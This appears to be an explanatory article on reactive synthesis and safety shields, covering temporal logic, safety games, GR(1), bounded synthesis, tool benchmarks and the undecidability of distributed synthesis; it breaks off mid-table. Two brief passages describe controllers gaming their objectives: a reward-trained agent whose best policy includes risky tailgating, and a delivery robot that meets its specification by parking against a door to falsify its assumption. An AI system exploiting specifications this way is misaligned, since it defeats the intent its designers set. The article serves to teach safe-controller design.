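# Reactive synthesis and shields for multi-agent systems

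## What are reactive synthesis and shielding?

Reactive synthesis automatically constructs a controller from a logical description of how it must behave. The controller satisfies that description whatever its environment does. Shielding applies the same methods more narrowly, to enforce a safety requirement on another controller, often a learned one. A shield is a synthesised component attached to that controller. It corrects unsafe actions or removes them from the available options, so that the requirement always holds.

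Reactive synthesis and shielding both concern reactive systems, which read an input and give an output at every step, without end. A payroll program is not reactive, because it reads its data, prints a result and stops. Finkbeiner's *Synthesis of Reactive Systems* lists hardware circuits, communication protocols and embedded controllers as typical reactive systems. A simple example is a car that follows another car on a single-lane track. At every step, its controller reads the sensors and decides whether to brake. The following car cannot overtake or influence the car in front.

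### Inputs, outputs and strategies

The rear car's controller sets one output variable, *brake*. Its input variables are *lead* (the front car is braking), *clear* (the gap is wide enough), *crash* (the cars touch) and *arrive* (the rear car has reached the station at the end of the track). The environment is everything that determines the inputs, including the front car, the road surface and the laws of motion. A trace is the infinite record of the values of all these variables at every step.

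A strategy is a rule that gives the next output for every history the controller may observe. Some strategies need unlimited memory. A Mealy machine is a strategy that needs only a finite number of memory states. In *Shield Synthesis*, Bloem, Könighofer and colleagues (2015) define it by a finite set of states, an initial state and two functions. Both functions take the current state and input; one gives the next state and the other gives the output.

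Suppose the rear car should brake whenever the front car brakes, and for one step longer. A machine with two states, "calm" and "wary", can do this. It brakes in "calm" only if *lead* is true, and always brakes in "wary". From either state, it goes to "wary" if *lead* is true and to "calm" if not. If it starts in "calm" and *lead* is false, true, false, false, its output is false, true, true, false.

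In this model, the environment moves first and the machine responds within the same step. Finkbeiner's lecture notes instead use Moore machines, whose output depends only on the state, so the controller chooses its output before reading the current input. A Moore machine could brake in the same step as the front car only by chance or by always braking. The examples below use the Mealy order.

### Temporal logic, safety and liveness

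Engineers usually write the specification, a description of the wanted behaviour, in linear temporal logic (LTL), which Amir Pnueli introduced in 1977. An LTL formula is true or false of a whole trace. It consists of variables, connectives (not, and, or, if–then) and operators that refer to later steps.

| Operator | Example | Meaning of the example |
|---|---|---|
| G, "always" | G ¬*crash* | The cars never touch. |
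| X, "next" | G(*lead* → X *brake*) | Whenever the front car brakes, the rear car brakes one step later. |
| U, "until" | *brake* U *clear* | The rear car brakes at every step until the gap is clear, and the gap does become clear. |
| F, "eventually" | F *arrive* | The rear car reaches the station at some step. |

The formulas nest from the inside out. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues, 2017) shows this with an example of the same shape as the second row. In that row, X *brake* means that *brake* is true at the next step, and the G in front requires the whole condition to hold at every step. The formula is true of a trace exactly when, for every step i, either *lead* is false at i or *brake* is true at i + 1.

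Such requirements fall into two kinds, depending on whether a finite run can show a violation. A finite run can show a violation of G ¬*crash*, because if the cars touch at step 40, nothing that happens afterwards repairs the trace. *Safety and Liveness* (Tripakis, 2019) defines a safety property as one where every violating trace has a finite beginning after which no continuation can satisfy the property. No finite run can show a violation of F *arrive*, because even after a million steps without an arrival, the car may still arrive. Requirements of this kind are liveness properties.

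A requirement worded as a goal can be a safety property. Könighofer, Bloem and colleagues (2025), in *Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, classify "The drone reaches its target within 30 minutes" as a safety property, because if the drone has not arrived after 30 minutes, the requirement has been violated. Without the deadline, it would be a liveness property. Many requirements combine safety and liveness. Alpern and Schneider (1986), in *Recognizing Safety and Liveness*, split any property that a Büchi automaton (a finite automaton that reads infinite sequences) can express into a safety part and a liveness part. This applies to every LTL formula, since each has a Büchi automaton. For example, *brake* U *clear* splits into the safety property "the car does not release the brake before the gap is clear" and the liveness property "the gap eventually becomes clear".

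Shields normally enforce safety properties. For a liveness property, a shield can at most keep the system out of states from which it can no longer reach the goal, such as a drone having an empty battery halfway to its destination. The controller being shielded still has to fly the drone there.

### Church's problem

In 1957 the logician Alonzo Church asked for a general method of building a machine from a specification. As Thomas summarizes it, the task is to construct a finite-state procedure that turns any input sequence, letter by letter, into an output sequence such that the pair satisfies the specification. Working letter by letter makes this difficult, because the procedure must give each output before it reads the next input and cannot take an output back.

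It helps to compare three conditions, each stronger than the one before.

A formula is satisfiable if at least one trace makes it true, but a controller may be unable to guarantee such a trace. For example, F *lead*, "the front car eventually brakes", is satisfiable, but the rear car cannot make the front car brake. Gastin (2006) makes the same point with a single input bit in *Distributed synthesis*.

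The next condition is that for every input sequence, some output sequence satisfies the specification. Walukiewicz stresses in *Synthesis with finite automata* that this still does not guarantee that a controller exists. For example, G(*brake* ↔ X *lead*) requires the rear car to brake exactly when the front car will brake one step later. Given a full recording of the front car's journey, one could write down the right braking sequence. But the controller has to choose its output at step n, before it knows *lead* at step n + 1, and whichever output it chooses, the front car may do the opposite.

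A specification is realizable, the strongest of the three, if one strategy satisfies it against every behaviour of the environment.

A fixed amount of foresight would be enough to satisfy the specification in the last example. Walukiewicz gives a specification for which no fixed amount is enough. Adapted to the cars, it requires that the front car brakes infinitely often if and only if the rear car brakes only finitely often. Whatever the front car does over its whole journey, the rear car could satisfy this by either always braking or never braking. But if the front car drives on without braking, the rear car must brake at some point, since otherwise both cars would brake only finitely often. Once it does, the front car brakes once and drives on until the rear car brakes again, which it must do for the same reason. If the front car keeps repeating this, both cars brake infinitely often,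 which violates the specification.

Unrealizable specifications also arise from ordinary oversights. A coffee machine in Finkbeiner's *Tutorial* must brew for two cycles after someone presses "start", and must stop immediately and permanently after someone presses "power off". Each rule is sensible, but the machine cannot satisfy both if a customer presses "power off" right after "start".

According to *Reactive Synthesis* (Piterman, 2022), Emerson and Clarke, and likewise Manna and Wolper, reduced temporal logic synthesis to satisfiability in the early 1980s and left out the adversarial environment; Pnueli and Rosner later settled the realizability question for LTL. Büchi and Landweber had already solved the problem for Church's more expressive logic in 1969 by treating it as a game between system and environment. Their solution also shows that if any strategy satisfies the specification,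 some finite-state machine does too, so the system never needs unbounded memory.

### Verification, synthesis and shielding

Synthesis is related to verification, which is older, and shielding uses ideas from both. The three differ in what the engineer starts with and what each method produces.

| Task | Starting point | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Verification | A finished controller and a specification | A verdict on whether the controller satisfies the specification |
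| Synthesis | A complete specification | A controller, or the answer that none exists |
| Shielding | A safety property, usually with a model of the environment; the other controller may stay unknown | A component that corrects or restricts the other controller's actions |

Bloem and colleagues proposed shields in 2015 for cases in which verification and synthesis both fail. Verifying a complex design can take too much computation, and it is impossible when a supplier does not share the source code. Synthesis needs a complete specification, and writing one can be as hard as building the controller by hand.

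A system can satisfy an incomplete specification and still behave oddly. For example, G ¬*crash* alone allows a rear car that brakes forever. Finkbeiner gives the example of a hardware arbiter that shares a resource between two clients. The specification requires an answer to every request and forbids simultaneous grants, but a circuit can satisfy it by ignoring all requests and alternating between the clients. A shield avoids this problem because it enforces only the critical properties in the specification and leaves all other behavior to the controller it is attached to.

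Bloem and colleagues require a shield to have correctness and minimum interference. Correctness means that the combined system satisfies the properties. Minimum interference means that the shield changes the controller's output only when it must, and then as little as possible. In their example, two crossing roads must never both have a green light. A shield that kept every light red all day would be correct, but useless because it would stop all traffic even when the controller's output was safe.

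A shield also has to act before a collision becomes unavoidable. Suppose the track is divided into cells, and the rear car is moving at three cells per step and can lose at most one unit of speed per step. If it brakes immediately, it still moves two cells and then one before stopping, three in all. If the front car is stationary and only two free cells separate them, no action can prevent a collision. The shield has to keep the car out of that state, which means intervening while everything still looks fine. Alshiekh and colleagues illustrate this with a car heading for a cliff, and call such planning ahead the true power of synthesis. Solving a safety game, a two-player game in which the system must stay within a set of safe states forever, identifies the states to avoid.

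### Why learned controllers made shields attractive

In reinforcement learning, an agent tries actions, receives a numerical reward after each one, and gradually learns a policy (a rule for choosing actions) that should earn a high total reward. The obvious way to discourage accidents is to subtract from the reward whenever one happens.

Könighofer and colleagues explain why penalizing unsafe behavior doesn't guarantee safety. The agent has to explore to learn what its actions lead to, so it discovers some dangers by running into them. Safety isn't guaranteed after training either, when the agent only picks the action it currently rates best. One reason is that an unsafe action can increase the expected reward. Suppose an agent loses 100 points for a collision, and tailgating causes one in a thousand cases. The average penalty for tailgating is then 0.1 points. If tailgating also saves time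 worth 0.2 points, the policy with the highest expected reward includes it. With a larger penalty, tailgating has to save more time to be worthwhile, but it isn't ruled out.

The same article compares the two approaches in a small simulation where a drone learns to deliver packages on a grid it shares with a second drone. The shield is built from a worst-case model in which the second drone tries to ram the first. The learners with and without a shield both lost reward for violating safety. Over five runs, the unshielded learner learned to avoid collisions and ended with a similar reward, but only after many collisions. The shielded learner never violated safety and finished learning in a fraction of the time. One grid world is weak evidence about learning speed elsewhere, but the shield's construction guarantees safety if its model of the environment is right. *Safe Reinforcement Learning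 via Shielding for POMDPs* reports a similar contrast for learners that see only part of their surroundings, which explored safely only with a shield.

Alshiekh and colleagues place the shield either before the learner, where it supplies a list of safe actions, or after it, where it replaces unsafe choices. In both positions, the shield depends very little on how the learner works internally, so its safety guarantee holds throughout training.

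### Several agents

If the front car also has a learned controller, the two cars form a multi-agent system, in which several decision-makers act in one environment. The tuple of actions they all take in one step is a joint action, and safety depends on the joint action. At a short distance, both cars can accelerate or both can brake without harm, but if the front car brakes and the rear car accelerates, they collide. Nobody can therefore label "the rear car accelerates" safe or unsafe without knowing what the front car does in the same step.

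Under full observability, every decision-maker sees the complete current state, here the positions and speeds of all cars, but not which actions the others are about to choose. Under partial observability, a decision-maker sees only part of the state, which limits its possible strategies. Gastin models this limit by making the controller a function of the observable events alone. For example, if the last driver in a column of three cars sees only the middle car, two histories that differ only in the first car's braking look the same to that driver, so any strategy for the last car must give the same output after both.

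A central shield sees the whole state and can change every agent's action, so the problem is much like the one for a single controller, with joint actions in place of single ones. It also needs a working connection to every agent at every step. A local shield uses one agent's information and changes only that agent's actions. It doesn't need the connection, but its choices must still be compatible with other agents' choices, which it may not see. This can be hard to achieve. Around 1990, Pnueli and Rosner showed that no algorithm solves the synthesis problem for distributed systems in general, even with only two independent processes. Designing shields for a team therefore involves working out what each agent must know for the team to stay safe.

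## How is a controller computed from a temporal specification?

Most synthesis tools translate the formula into a deterministic automaton, treat the automaton as a game between the system and its environment, find a winning strategy for the system, and write that strategy as a finite-state machine. *SemML 2.0* (Křetínský, Meggendorfer and Prokop, 2026) describes a current tool, SemML, that works this way.

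### From formula to machine

The earlier rule G(*lead* → X *brake*) requires the rear car to brake one step after the front car does. A deterministic automaton with three states can check this rule. It reads a trace one step at a time, and its current state and the values at that step determine its next state.

| State | What the rest of the trace must satisfy | Next state |
|---|---|---|
| free | the rule itself | "due" if *lead* is true, otherwise "free" |
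| due | *brake* at this step, and the rule | "failed" if *brake* is false; otherwise "due" if *lead* is true and "free" if not |
| failed | impossible to satisfy | "failed" |

SemML labels every state of its automata with formulas like those in the middle column. It can work out a state's successors from the formulas alone, without building the rest of the automaton.

At each step of the game, the environment chooses *lead*, the system then chooses *brake*, and the automaton moves accordingly. The system wins if the play never reaches "failed". One winning strategy is to brake in "due" and do anything in "free".

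The last step turns this strategy into a machine, and the free choice allows several. If the rear car never brakes in "free", the result is a two-state machine that brakes exactly one step after the front car. If it copies *lead* in "free", the result is the "calm" and "wary" machine from the previous section. If it always brakes in "free", both states behave alike and merge into one. This is the smallest machine, but the car never moves. The game solver by Křetínský and colleagues returns strategies that keep several correct choices per state, and a later stage searches the permitted machines for a small one. (Shields also start from strategies that keep many choices open.) To produce a hardware circuit, the tool then encodes each machine state as a string of bits and computes a Boolean function for every bit and every output.

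### Solving a safety game

The strategy was easy to find here because the game had only three states. For larger games, the algorithm works backwards from the states the system must avoid.

Let S be the finite set of game states and Safe the subset in which the play must stay. Let δ(s, i, o) be the state that follows s when the environment chooses input i and the system answers with output o. For any set X of states, the controllable predecessor of X contains the states from which the system can make sure that the next state lies in X:

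CPre(X) = { s ∈ S : for every input i there is an output o with δ(s, i, o) ∈ X }.

If the system had to choose its output before seeing the input, as in a Moore machine, the definition would instead require one output that works for every input.

The algorithm starts with W₀ = Safe and repeats

Wₖ₊₁ = Safe ∩ CPre(Wₖ)

until nothing changes. Every pass either removes at least one state or ends the computation, so a game with N states needs at most N removing passes. The final set W satisfies W = Safe ∩ CPre(W), which makes it a fixed point. The empty set is a fixed point too, but W is the greatest one, because the algorithm begins with all safe states and removes only those that it has to.

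W is the winning region. From any state in W, the system can answer every input with a move that keeps the play in W, so it can stay there forever. From a safe state that the algorithm removed in pass k, the environment can choose an input after which every answer leads to an unsafe state or to one removed in an earlier pass, so it can force a violation within k steps. Therefore, from every state, either the system or the environment has a winning strategy.

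### The following car, worked by hand

The state of the car game is a pair (g, v). The gap g is the number of cells from the rear car to the front car, so g = 1 means neighboring cells and g ≤ 0 means a collision. The speed v of the rear car runs from 0 to 3. At each step, the front car advances by w cells, with w from 0 to 3, so it can stop instantly. The rear car changes its speed by at most 1 and moves at the new speed u, which leaves a gap of g + w − u. To keep the game finite, all gaps above 10 count as 10. Safe consists of the 40 states with g ≥ 1.

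Only w = 0 needs checking, because a front car that moves leaves a larger gap, which never hurts the rear car in this game.

In the first pass, the algorithm removes the states that lead to a collision even under the hardest braking. From speed 2, the car can slow to 1, which still shrinks a gap of 1 to 0, so the algorithm removes (1,2). From speed 3, the car can slow only to 2, which is too fast for a gap of 1 or 2, so the algorithm also removes (1,3) and (2,3).

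Pass one keeps the state (3,3) because braking leads to (1,2), where the cars haven't touched yet. But pass one also removes (1,2), so pass two removes (3,3). In pass three, (4,3) leads to (2,2), which leads to (1,1), which leads to (1,0), and all of these are still in the set. Pass three removes no states, and 36 remain.

| Smallest gap still in the set | v = 0 | v = 1 | v = 2 | v = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
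| At the start | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| After pass one | 1 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| After pass two | 1 | 1 | 2 | 4 |

The last row agrees with a direct calculation. A car that brakes as hard as it can from speed v still covers (v − 1) + (v − 2) + … + 1 = v(v − 1)/2 cells, and one cell must remain at the end. The winning region is therefore

g ≥ 1 + v(v − 1)/2.

The state (3,3) is the car from the previous section with only two free cells in front of it.

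The region also gives the strategy. Against a stationary front car, a new speed u is acceptable exactly if the resulting state (g − u, u) lies in the region, which means g ≥ 1 + u(u + 1)/2. The gap must be at least 1 for the rear car to stop, 2 for speed 1, 4 for speed 2 and 7 for speed 3. At (5,2), for example, the rear car may slow to 1 or stay at 2. Accelerating to 3 would leave a gap of 2, and the car would collide at the next step even if it braked fully.

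This game represents the environment only by the set of moves open to it. *Formal Synthesis of Controllers for Safety-Critical Autonomous Systems* (Yin, Gao and Yu, 2024) describes the general form of such a model as a transition relation that assigns a set of possible next states to each state and control input. The set can cover disturbances, imprecise actuators and other agents. Real gaps and speeds are continuous, so engineers first abstract them into finitely many states and then solve the finite game.

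### What liveness adds

The specification has to include a liveness property to make the rear car drive at all, and removing bad states is then no longer enough.

The simplest case is a reachability game, in which the system must visit a target set F at least once. The algorithm starts with F and keeps adding states from which the system can force the play into the set at the next step. *Control and Synthesis, from a Distributed Perspective* (Muscholl, 2018) calls the result an attractor. Its n-th stage contains the states from which the system can force the play into F in at most n moves. A safety game can be solved by the same computation, run for the environment instead of the system. In the car game, the states that the algorithm removed are the environment's attractor of the collisions.

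In a Büchi game, the system must visit F infinitely often. The algorithm computes the attractor of F, discards the members of F from which the system cannot force the play back into that attractor, and repeats with the smaller target. Each round requires one more guaranteed visit. Suppose the rear car must move infinitely often. If the front car stops permanently, each further move by the rear car shrinks the gap between them by at least one cell, and the gap is at most ten cells. The target therefore shrinks round by round until it is empty, so the system cannot win from any state. An engineer would conclude that the specification is missing an assumption about the front car.

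Büchi games don't cover all of LTL, because deterministic Büchi automata cannot express every LTL formula. One example is F G ¬*lead*, "from some step on, the front car never brakes again". Suppose a deterministic automaton accepted exactly the traces that satisfy this formula, by visiting accepting states infinitely often. Consider a trace in which the front car brakes once after each visit to an accepting state and at no other time. Another visit must always follow, since the trace would satisfy the formula if the front car never braked again. The automaton therefore visits accepting states infinitely often and accepts the trace, even though the front car brakes infinitely often and the trace violates the formula.

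Parity automata solve this problem by giving each state a number, its priority. A run is accepting if the highest priority that occurs infinitely often is even. For F G ¬*lead*, two states are enough, one with priority 1 for steps at which the front car brakes and one with priority 0 for all other steps. Every LTL formula has a deterministic parity automaton, and the game played on it is a parity game. As Muscholl explains, the winner of a parity game can choose each move from the current state alone. The controller therefore needs to remember only the state of the game. The classical algorithm takes about Nᵈ time for N states and d priorities, and newer ones reduce the exponent to about log d. Muscholl lists the existence of a polynomial-time algorithm as an open question.

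### Where the two exponentials come from

Pnueli and Rosner proved in 1989 that LTL synthesis is 2EXPTIME-complete. An algorithm can solve it in time 2^(2^p(n)), where n is the length of the formula and p is a polynomial, and every algorithm takes doubly exponential time in the worst case.

The first exponential growth in size occurs when the tool translates the formula into a nondeterministic Büchi automaton, which may have several possible next states and accepts a trace if at least one run succeeds. Each state records which parts of the formula the rest of the trace must satisfy, and n parts have up to 2ⁿ combinations.

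The second arises when the tool makes this automaton deterministic. A nondeterministic automaton for F G ¬*lead* can guess the step at which the front car has braked for the last time, because the trace is already fixed and only one run has to succeed. In a game, the environment could refute any guess with its next move, so the deterministic automaton has to follow all the guesses at once. An automaton with k states has 2ᵏ sets of states. For infinite traces, tracking the current set is not quite enough, but Muscholl lists several constructions that stay within a single exponential. If a formula has five relevant parts, the first automaton can have 2⁵ = 32 states, which have 2³² subsets, more than four billion.

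Solving the game keeps the total running time doubly exponential. The game has doubly exponentially many states but only exponentially many priorities, and raising a doubly exponential number to an exponential power leaves it doubly exponential.

This is the worst case, and many practical formulas stay far below it. A winning strategy often reaches only a small part of the automaton, so a tool by Křetínský and colleagues alternates between building a piece of the automaton and checking whether that piece already decides the game. A machine-learning model ranks the unexplored choices by how promising they look. A wrong ranking slows the search, but the result is still correct because the tool has to find a strategy that wins the game.

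### A cheaper fragment

Another way round the cost is to restrict the formulas. In 2006 Piterman, Pnueli and Sa'ar proposed a fragment of LTL with the name generalized reactivity of rank 1, or GR(1). A GR(1) specification contains initial conditions, safety rules that relate one step to the next, and a liveness part of the form

(G F a₁ ∧ … ∧ G F aₘ) → (G F b₁ ∧ … ∧ G F bₙ).

G F means "infinitely often". If the environment makes every assumption aᵢ true infinitely often, the system must do the same for every goal bⱼ.

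The two cars fit this form, with the single assumption "the front car moves infinitely often" and the single goal "the rear car moves infinitely often". The earlier game had no winning strategy because the front car could stop forever. With the assumption, the rear car has to meet its goal only if the front car keeps moving. A rear car that starts from rest can win by moving one cell whenever the gap is at least 2 and otherwise standing still.

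The algorithm for solving a GR(1) game nests three fixed points. The system pursues its goals in order, returning to the first after the last. At each state, it must be able either to get closer to the current goal or to keep the play where some assumption stays false until it can make progress again. If it waits forever, the environment has violated an assumption, so the specification still holds. The controller needs only the game state and a counter for the current goal.

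This takes time of about N³, where N is the number of states of the design. The time is still exponential in the number of Boolean variables, since 20 variables already give about a million states, but a second exponential is avoided because the specification is already close to a deterministic automaton. This form of specification is less expressive, and engineers often have to add auxiliary variables to fit a requirement into it. A controller can also satisfy the implication by making its assumption false. For example, a delivery robot that relies on people repeatedly opening a door can satisfy the formula by parking against the door, because it no longer has to reach its goal once the assumption fails.

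### Searching for small machines

Bounded synthesis, which Schewe and Finkbeiner introduced in 2007, accepts any LTL formula and limits the size of the controller instead. The tool first searches for a one-state machine that satisfies the formula, then a two-state machine, and so on.

For each machine size, the tool needs a correctness test that avoids deterministic automata. It translates the negation of the formula into a nondeterministic Büchi automaton, which accepts exactly the traces that violate the formula. It then considers all pairs of a machine state and an automaton state that can occur together. The machine is correct exactly when no reachable cycle of these pairs contains an accepting automaton state, because repeating such a cycle forever would produce a violating trace.

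To show that there is no such cycle, one can number the pairs so that the numbers never fall along a transition and rise whenever the automaton enters an accepting state. A bad cycle makes this impossible, because the numbers would have to rise along it and yet return to the same value. If there is no bad cycle, one can number each pair by the largest count of accepting states on any path leading to it. The tool uses a constraint solver to search for the machine's transitions, its outputs and the numbers together.

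Křetínský and colleagues use a specification in which a grant must follow each request at the next step, and only then. For the cars, it becomes G(*lead* ↔ X *brake*). A one-state machine can base its output only on the current value of *lead*, but the formula ties the output to the value one step earlier, so the solver reports that no one-state solution exists. A two-state machine can store the earlier value, and the solver finds a solution of that size.

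Bounded synthesis therefore tends to find small controllers quickly where they exist. It is still slow in the worst case, because some formulas have only enormous controllers. If the specification is unrealizable, the search would also continue up to a doubly exponential bound. Tools can avoid this by simultaneously searching for a small environment strategy that defeats every controller.

### How far the tools get

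Researchers compare their tools in an annual reactive synthesis competition, SYNTCOMP. The first edition, in 2014, had five tools and only safety specifications, according to Jacobs, Bloem and colleagues in *The First Reactive Synthesis Competition (SYNTCOMP 2014)* (2015). The organizers added a track for full LTL in 2016, according to *The 3rd Reactive Synthesis Competition (SYNTCOMP 2016)* (2016).

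*Natural Synthesis* (Schmitt, Cosler and colleagues, 2026) reports that the tool ltlsynt solved 1297 of 1586 benchmarks in the 2025 LTL synthesis track and SemML solved 1295. Both tools use games. The documentation for Spot, the software library that includes ltlsynt, describes a reduction to a parity game. The close finish is little evidence of which method is better, because new benchmarks had triggered an easily fixed crash in SemML. The SYNT 2026 workshop program scheduled the next edition's results for July 2026, so the ranking may have changed.

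Křetínský and colleagues later ran four tools on 1585 of the 2025 benchmarks, with a limit of 30 minutes for each.

| Tool | Realizability decided | Mealy machine built | Circuit built |
|---|---|---|---|
| SemML 2.0 | 1412 | 1391 | 1375 |
| SemML 1.0 | 1361 | not supported | 1273 |
| Strix | 1346 | 1314 | 1330 |
| ltlsynt | 1319 | 1204 | 1213 |

The tool's developers made these measurements themselves. All four tools solved 924 of the benchmarks in under ten seconds and none solved the hardest 128, so the differences between the tools come from only a few hundred benchmarks and are larger than they look.

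Egolf, Zhou and Tripakis (2026), in *Can LLMs Perform Synthesis?*, compared the language model GPT-5 with the synthesis tool ltlsynt on 433 realizable benchmarks from the 2025 set. GPT-5 had one attempt at each benchmark. A model checker, a program that tests a finished design against its specification, confirmed 229 of GPT-5's answers. Ltlsynt produced 396 solutions, taking 4.6 seconds on average, while GPT-5 averaged 107 seconds on the benchmarks it solved.

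*Natural Synthesis* reaches the opposite result with newer models and a feedback loop. A language model writes a circuit, or an environment strategy as evidence that the specification is unrealizable. A model checker then either proves the answer correct or returns a counterexample for the next attempt. GPT-5.5 solved 1392 of the 1586 benchmarks at the first attempt and 1467 after two rounds of counterexamples. With reasoning switched off, it solved 123. The paper's table also lists GPT-5 with 229 of 1586, but Egolf and colleagues had tried it on only 433 benchmarks, so the table overstates the progress.

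GPT-5.5 beats ltlsynt's competition score by 170 benchmarks, but its lead over game-based tools shrinks to about 75 when it is compared with SemML 2.0, which built 1392 circuits in a fast mode that accepts larger ones. The hardware and time limits also differed. The benchmarks are public, so a language model may have seen some of them in training, even though the experimenters removed names and comments. A language model's circuit must also pass a model checker before it is known to be correct, whereas a game solver's circuit is correct by construction.

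### One controller that cannot see everything

We have assumed so far that the controller sees the complete state of the game, but synthesis remains possible if a single controller sees only part of it. The controller tracks the set of states consistent with its past observations and actions, and the algorithm solves a game whose states are these sets.

The subset construction tracks the set B of states that the controller could be in. When the controller chooses output o, the algorithm collects all states that can follow from a member of B under o and some move of the environment. The controller then receives an observation, and the collected states that match it form the next set. A set is safe if all its members are safe, and the fixed-point computation above then applies with sets in place of states.

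Suppose the rear car's sensor reports only "near" for gaps of 1 to 3 and "far" for gaps of 4 or more. The controller has access to the rear car's speed but not to how far the front car has moved. Two journeys that both begin with the reading "far" show what the set is for.

- The rear car drives at speed 1 and holds it, and the reading changes to "near". The gap was at least 4 and has shrunk by at most 1, so it must be 3. The controller may hold speed 1 or stop.
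- The rear car drives at speed 2 and holds it, and the reading changes to "near". The gap must be 2 or 3, so the car has to slow to 1. If the next reading is "near" again, the gap may be 1, 2 or 3. The controller must stop, because at a gap of 1 even speed 1 causes a collision.

Both journeys end with the sensor reading "near" and a speed of 1, but the permitted actions differ. A controller that used only its current reading would have to stop in both cases. The only extra information a controller needs to store is the set of possible gaps.

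In the car game, hard braking is safe from every winning state, so a set of states is winning if all its members are. In other games, a set can be losing even when all its members are winning. For example, if a robot must turn left in one state and right in another, it can win from either when it knows which state it is in, but it loses if it cannot tell them apart.

A game with N states has 2ᴺ − 1 nonempty sets of states, so hidden information can make the game exponentially larger. With ten gaps and four known speeds, there are at most 4 × 1023 = 4092 sets, and few of them occur in practice. Hidden information doesn't change the complexity class for temporal logic specifications. Muscholl cites a 1999 result by Kupferman and Vardi that synthesis for CTL*, which includes LTL, is 2EXPTIME-complete with or without complete information. The construction depends on a single controller, which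 has access to all its past outputs. Two controllers with different sensors would each also have to account for the other's observations.

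## Why is synthesis undecidable for several agents that see different things?

A single controller with limited sensors can track the set of states it may be in. With two controllers, the right action for the front car may also depend on what the rear car is about to do, which depends on what the rear car's sensors have reported. The front car's controller would have to track those possible reports and what they reveal about the front car, and the rear car's controller would have to do the same for the front car's reports. In general, no finite record is enough, and synthesis is undecidable, meaning that no algorithm gives the right answer for every specification.

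### One program per process

*Distributed Reactive Systems Are Hard to Synthesize* (Pnueli and Rosner, 1990) starts from one temporal specification for the whole system and an architecture that defines which variables each process reads and writes. A solution is a set of finite-state programs, one for each process, that together satisfy the specification for every input from the environment.

All processes take their steps together, and the communication network is fixed in advance, as *Synthesis in Presence of Dynamic Links* (2020) describes the model. A synthesis algorithm therefore cannot add a missing link. If process p reads the variables I(p) and writes the variables O(p), its strategy is a function

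σₚ : (2^I(p))* → 2^O(p),

which gives p's next outputs for every finite history of p's own inputs. The specification may relate any variables, even if no process can read them all.

The problem is already hard for two processes with no link between them. Suppose process a reads u and writes x, and process b reads v and writes y. The formula G(x ↔ v) requires a to copy v, which it never receives, so no programs for a and b satisfy it, although a central controller that reads both inputs easily could.

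Other specifications are realizable only if the programs follow a common plan. In a game from Muscholl (2017, *Logic in Computer Science*), two processes, a and b, each receive one bit and answer with one bit. They win if at least one answer equals the other process's input. They always win if a repeats its bit and b answers with the opposite of its bit, because a's answer is correct when the inputs are equal and b's is correct when they differ. A synthesis algorithm would have to find such plans for plays that never end.

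Muscholl recounts that researchers before 1990 relied on synthesising one central controller and then splitting it into separate programs, and notes that the splitting step is itself undecidable.

### Two processes that have to count

The undecidability proof uses a trick that Muscholl shows with a small example. The environment can send a process "request n" by switching on a signal for n steps and then switching it off. The process must then print exactly n ones.

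A finite automaton cannot check this by reading one process's input and output, because it would have to remember n, which can exceed its number of states. It can check two processes against each other, with three rules:

- On request 1, a process prints a single one.
- If both signals start and end together, both processes print the same number of ones.
- If both signals end together but a's started one step earlier, a prints exactly one more than b.

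Suppose a receives request 2. If b received request 1, ending at the same step, b prints a single one and a has to print two. If b received request 40, no rule relates their outputs. But a's input is the same in both cases, so a has to print two ones in both. Since the outputs must match when both processes receive request 2 together, b also has to print two ones on request 2. The same argument then applies to request 3, and so on.

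This short specification forces both processes to count without limit, which no finite-state program can do. This cannot happen with a single controller, because Büchi and Landweber's theorem guarantees a finite-state solution whenever any strategy works.

### From counting to computing

The full proof replaces the ones with the computation of a Turing machine, an idealised computer that reads and writes symbols on an unlimited tape. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no algorithm can decide, for every such machine, whether it halts after starting on an empty tape. The full proof turns any machine M into a specification whose realizability depends on whether M halts. An algorithm for distributed synthesis would therefore solve the halting problem.

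A configuration describes the machine at one moment. It lists the tape cells visited so far, with the machine's internal state written in front of the cell it is reading. For example, suppose a machine starts in state A on a blank cell (_), writes 1, moves right and enters state B, then writes 1, moves left and halts in state S. Its three configurations are A_, 1B_ and S11.

In Gastin's version of the proof, request p asks for the p-th configuration. A process prints a filler symbol (#) until its signal ends, then one configuration, then filler forever. On request 1, it prints the first configuration. If both signals start and end together, the outputs must be equal at every step. If both end together but a's started one step earlier, a's configuration must follow from b's by one step of M. Here a receives request 2 and b receives request 1:

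| Step | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Signal to a (u) | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Output of a (x) | # | # | # | 1 | B | _ | # |
| Signal to b (v) | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Output of b (y) | # | # | # | A | _ | # | # |

A finite automaton can check the outputs column by column. One step of M changes only the symbols around the cell it is reading, so the outputs agree everywhere outside a window of three columns, here steps 4 to 6. Because the two processes print side by side, the automaton needs to remember only a few symbols. If a single process printed the configurations one after another, the automaton would have to remember a whole configuration to check the next one, and configurations have no maximum length.

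The argument is then the same as for counting. Suppose both processes print the correct configuration on request p. When a receives request p + 1, b may have received request p, so a must print the configuration that follows. It must print the same configuration in every play where it receives the same input, whatever b received. By the equality rule, b must also print this configuration on request p + 1. If either process printed a wrong configuration, some request to the other process would produce a play that violates the specification.

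Gastin then adds a rule that process a must never print the halting state. If M never halts, the processes can answer every request correctly without breaking this rule. If M halts in its p-th configuration, request p forces a to break the rule, as request 3 does for the machine above. Programs that meet the specification therefore exist exactly when M does not halt.

These programs may need unlimited memory, because a machine that keeps using new tape has longer and longer configurations. *Uniform Distributed Synthesis* (Finkbeiner and Schewe, 2005) gives a version for finite-state programs. A single start command makes a process print the whole run, one configuration after another. The environment can delay b's command by exactly the length of one configuration, so that b prints that configuration while a prints the next. Whenever the two processes print consecutive configurations at the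 same time, the specification requires the next two they print to be consecutive too. As before, both processes have to print the true run.

The specification also requires both processes to print the halting state again and again. If M halts, a finite-state program can store the finite run, print it and then repeat the halting state. If M never halts, a process that prints the true run never reaches the halting state. A solution therefore exists exactly when M halts.

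### What changes when a process can read the other's input

The proof depends on b giving the same answer to a request whatever a has received. Gastin shows how the proof fails if a can forward its input to b. Process a then prints the first configuration on request 1 and the second on every other request. Process b prints the second configuration if both processes receive the same request above 1 at the same time, and the first otherwise.

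| Request to a | Request to b | a prints | b prints | What the rules require |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | first | first | equal outputs |
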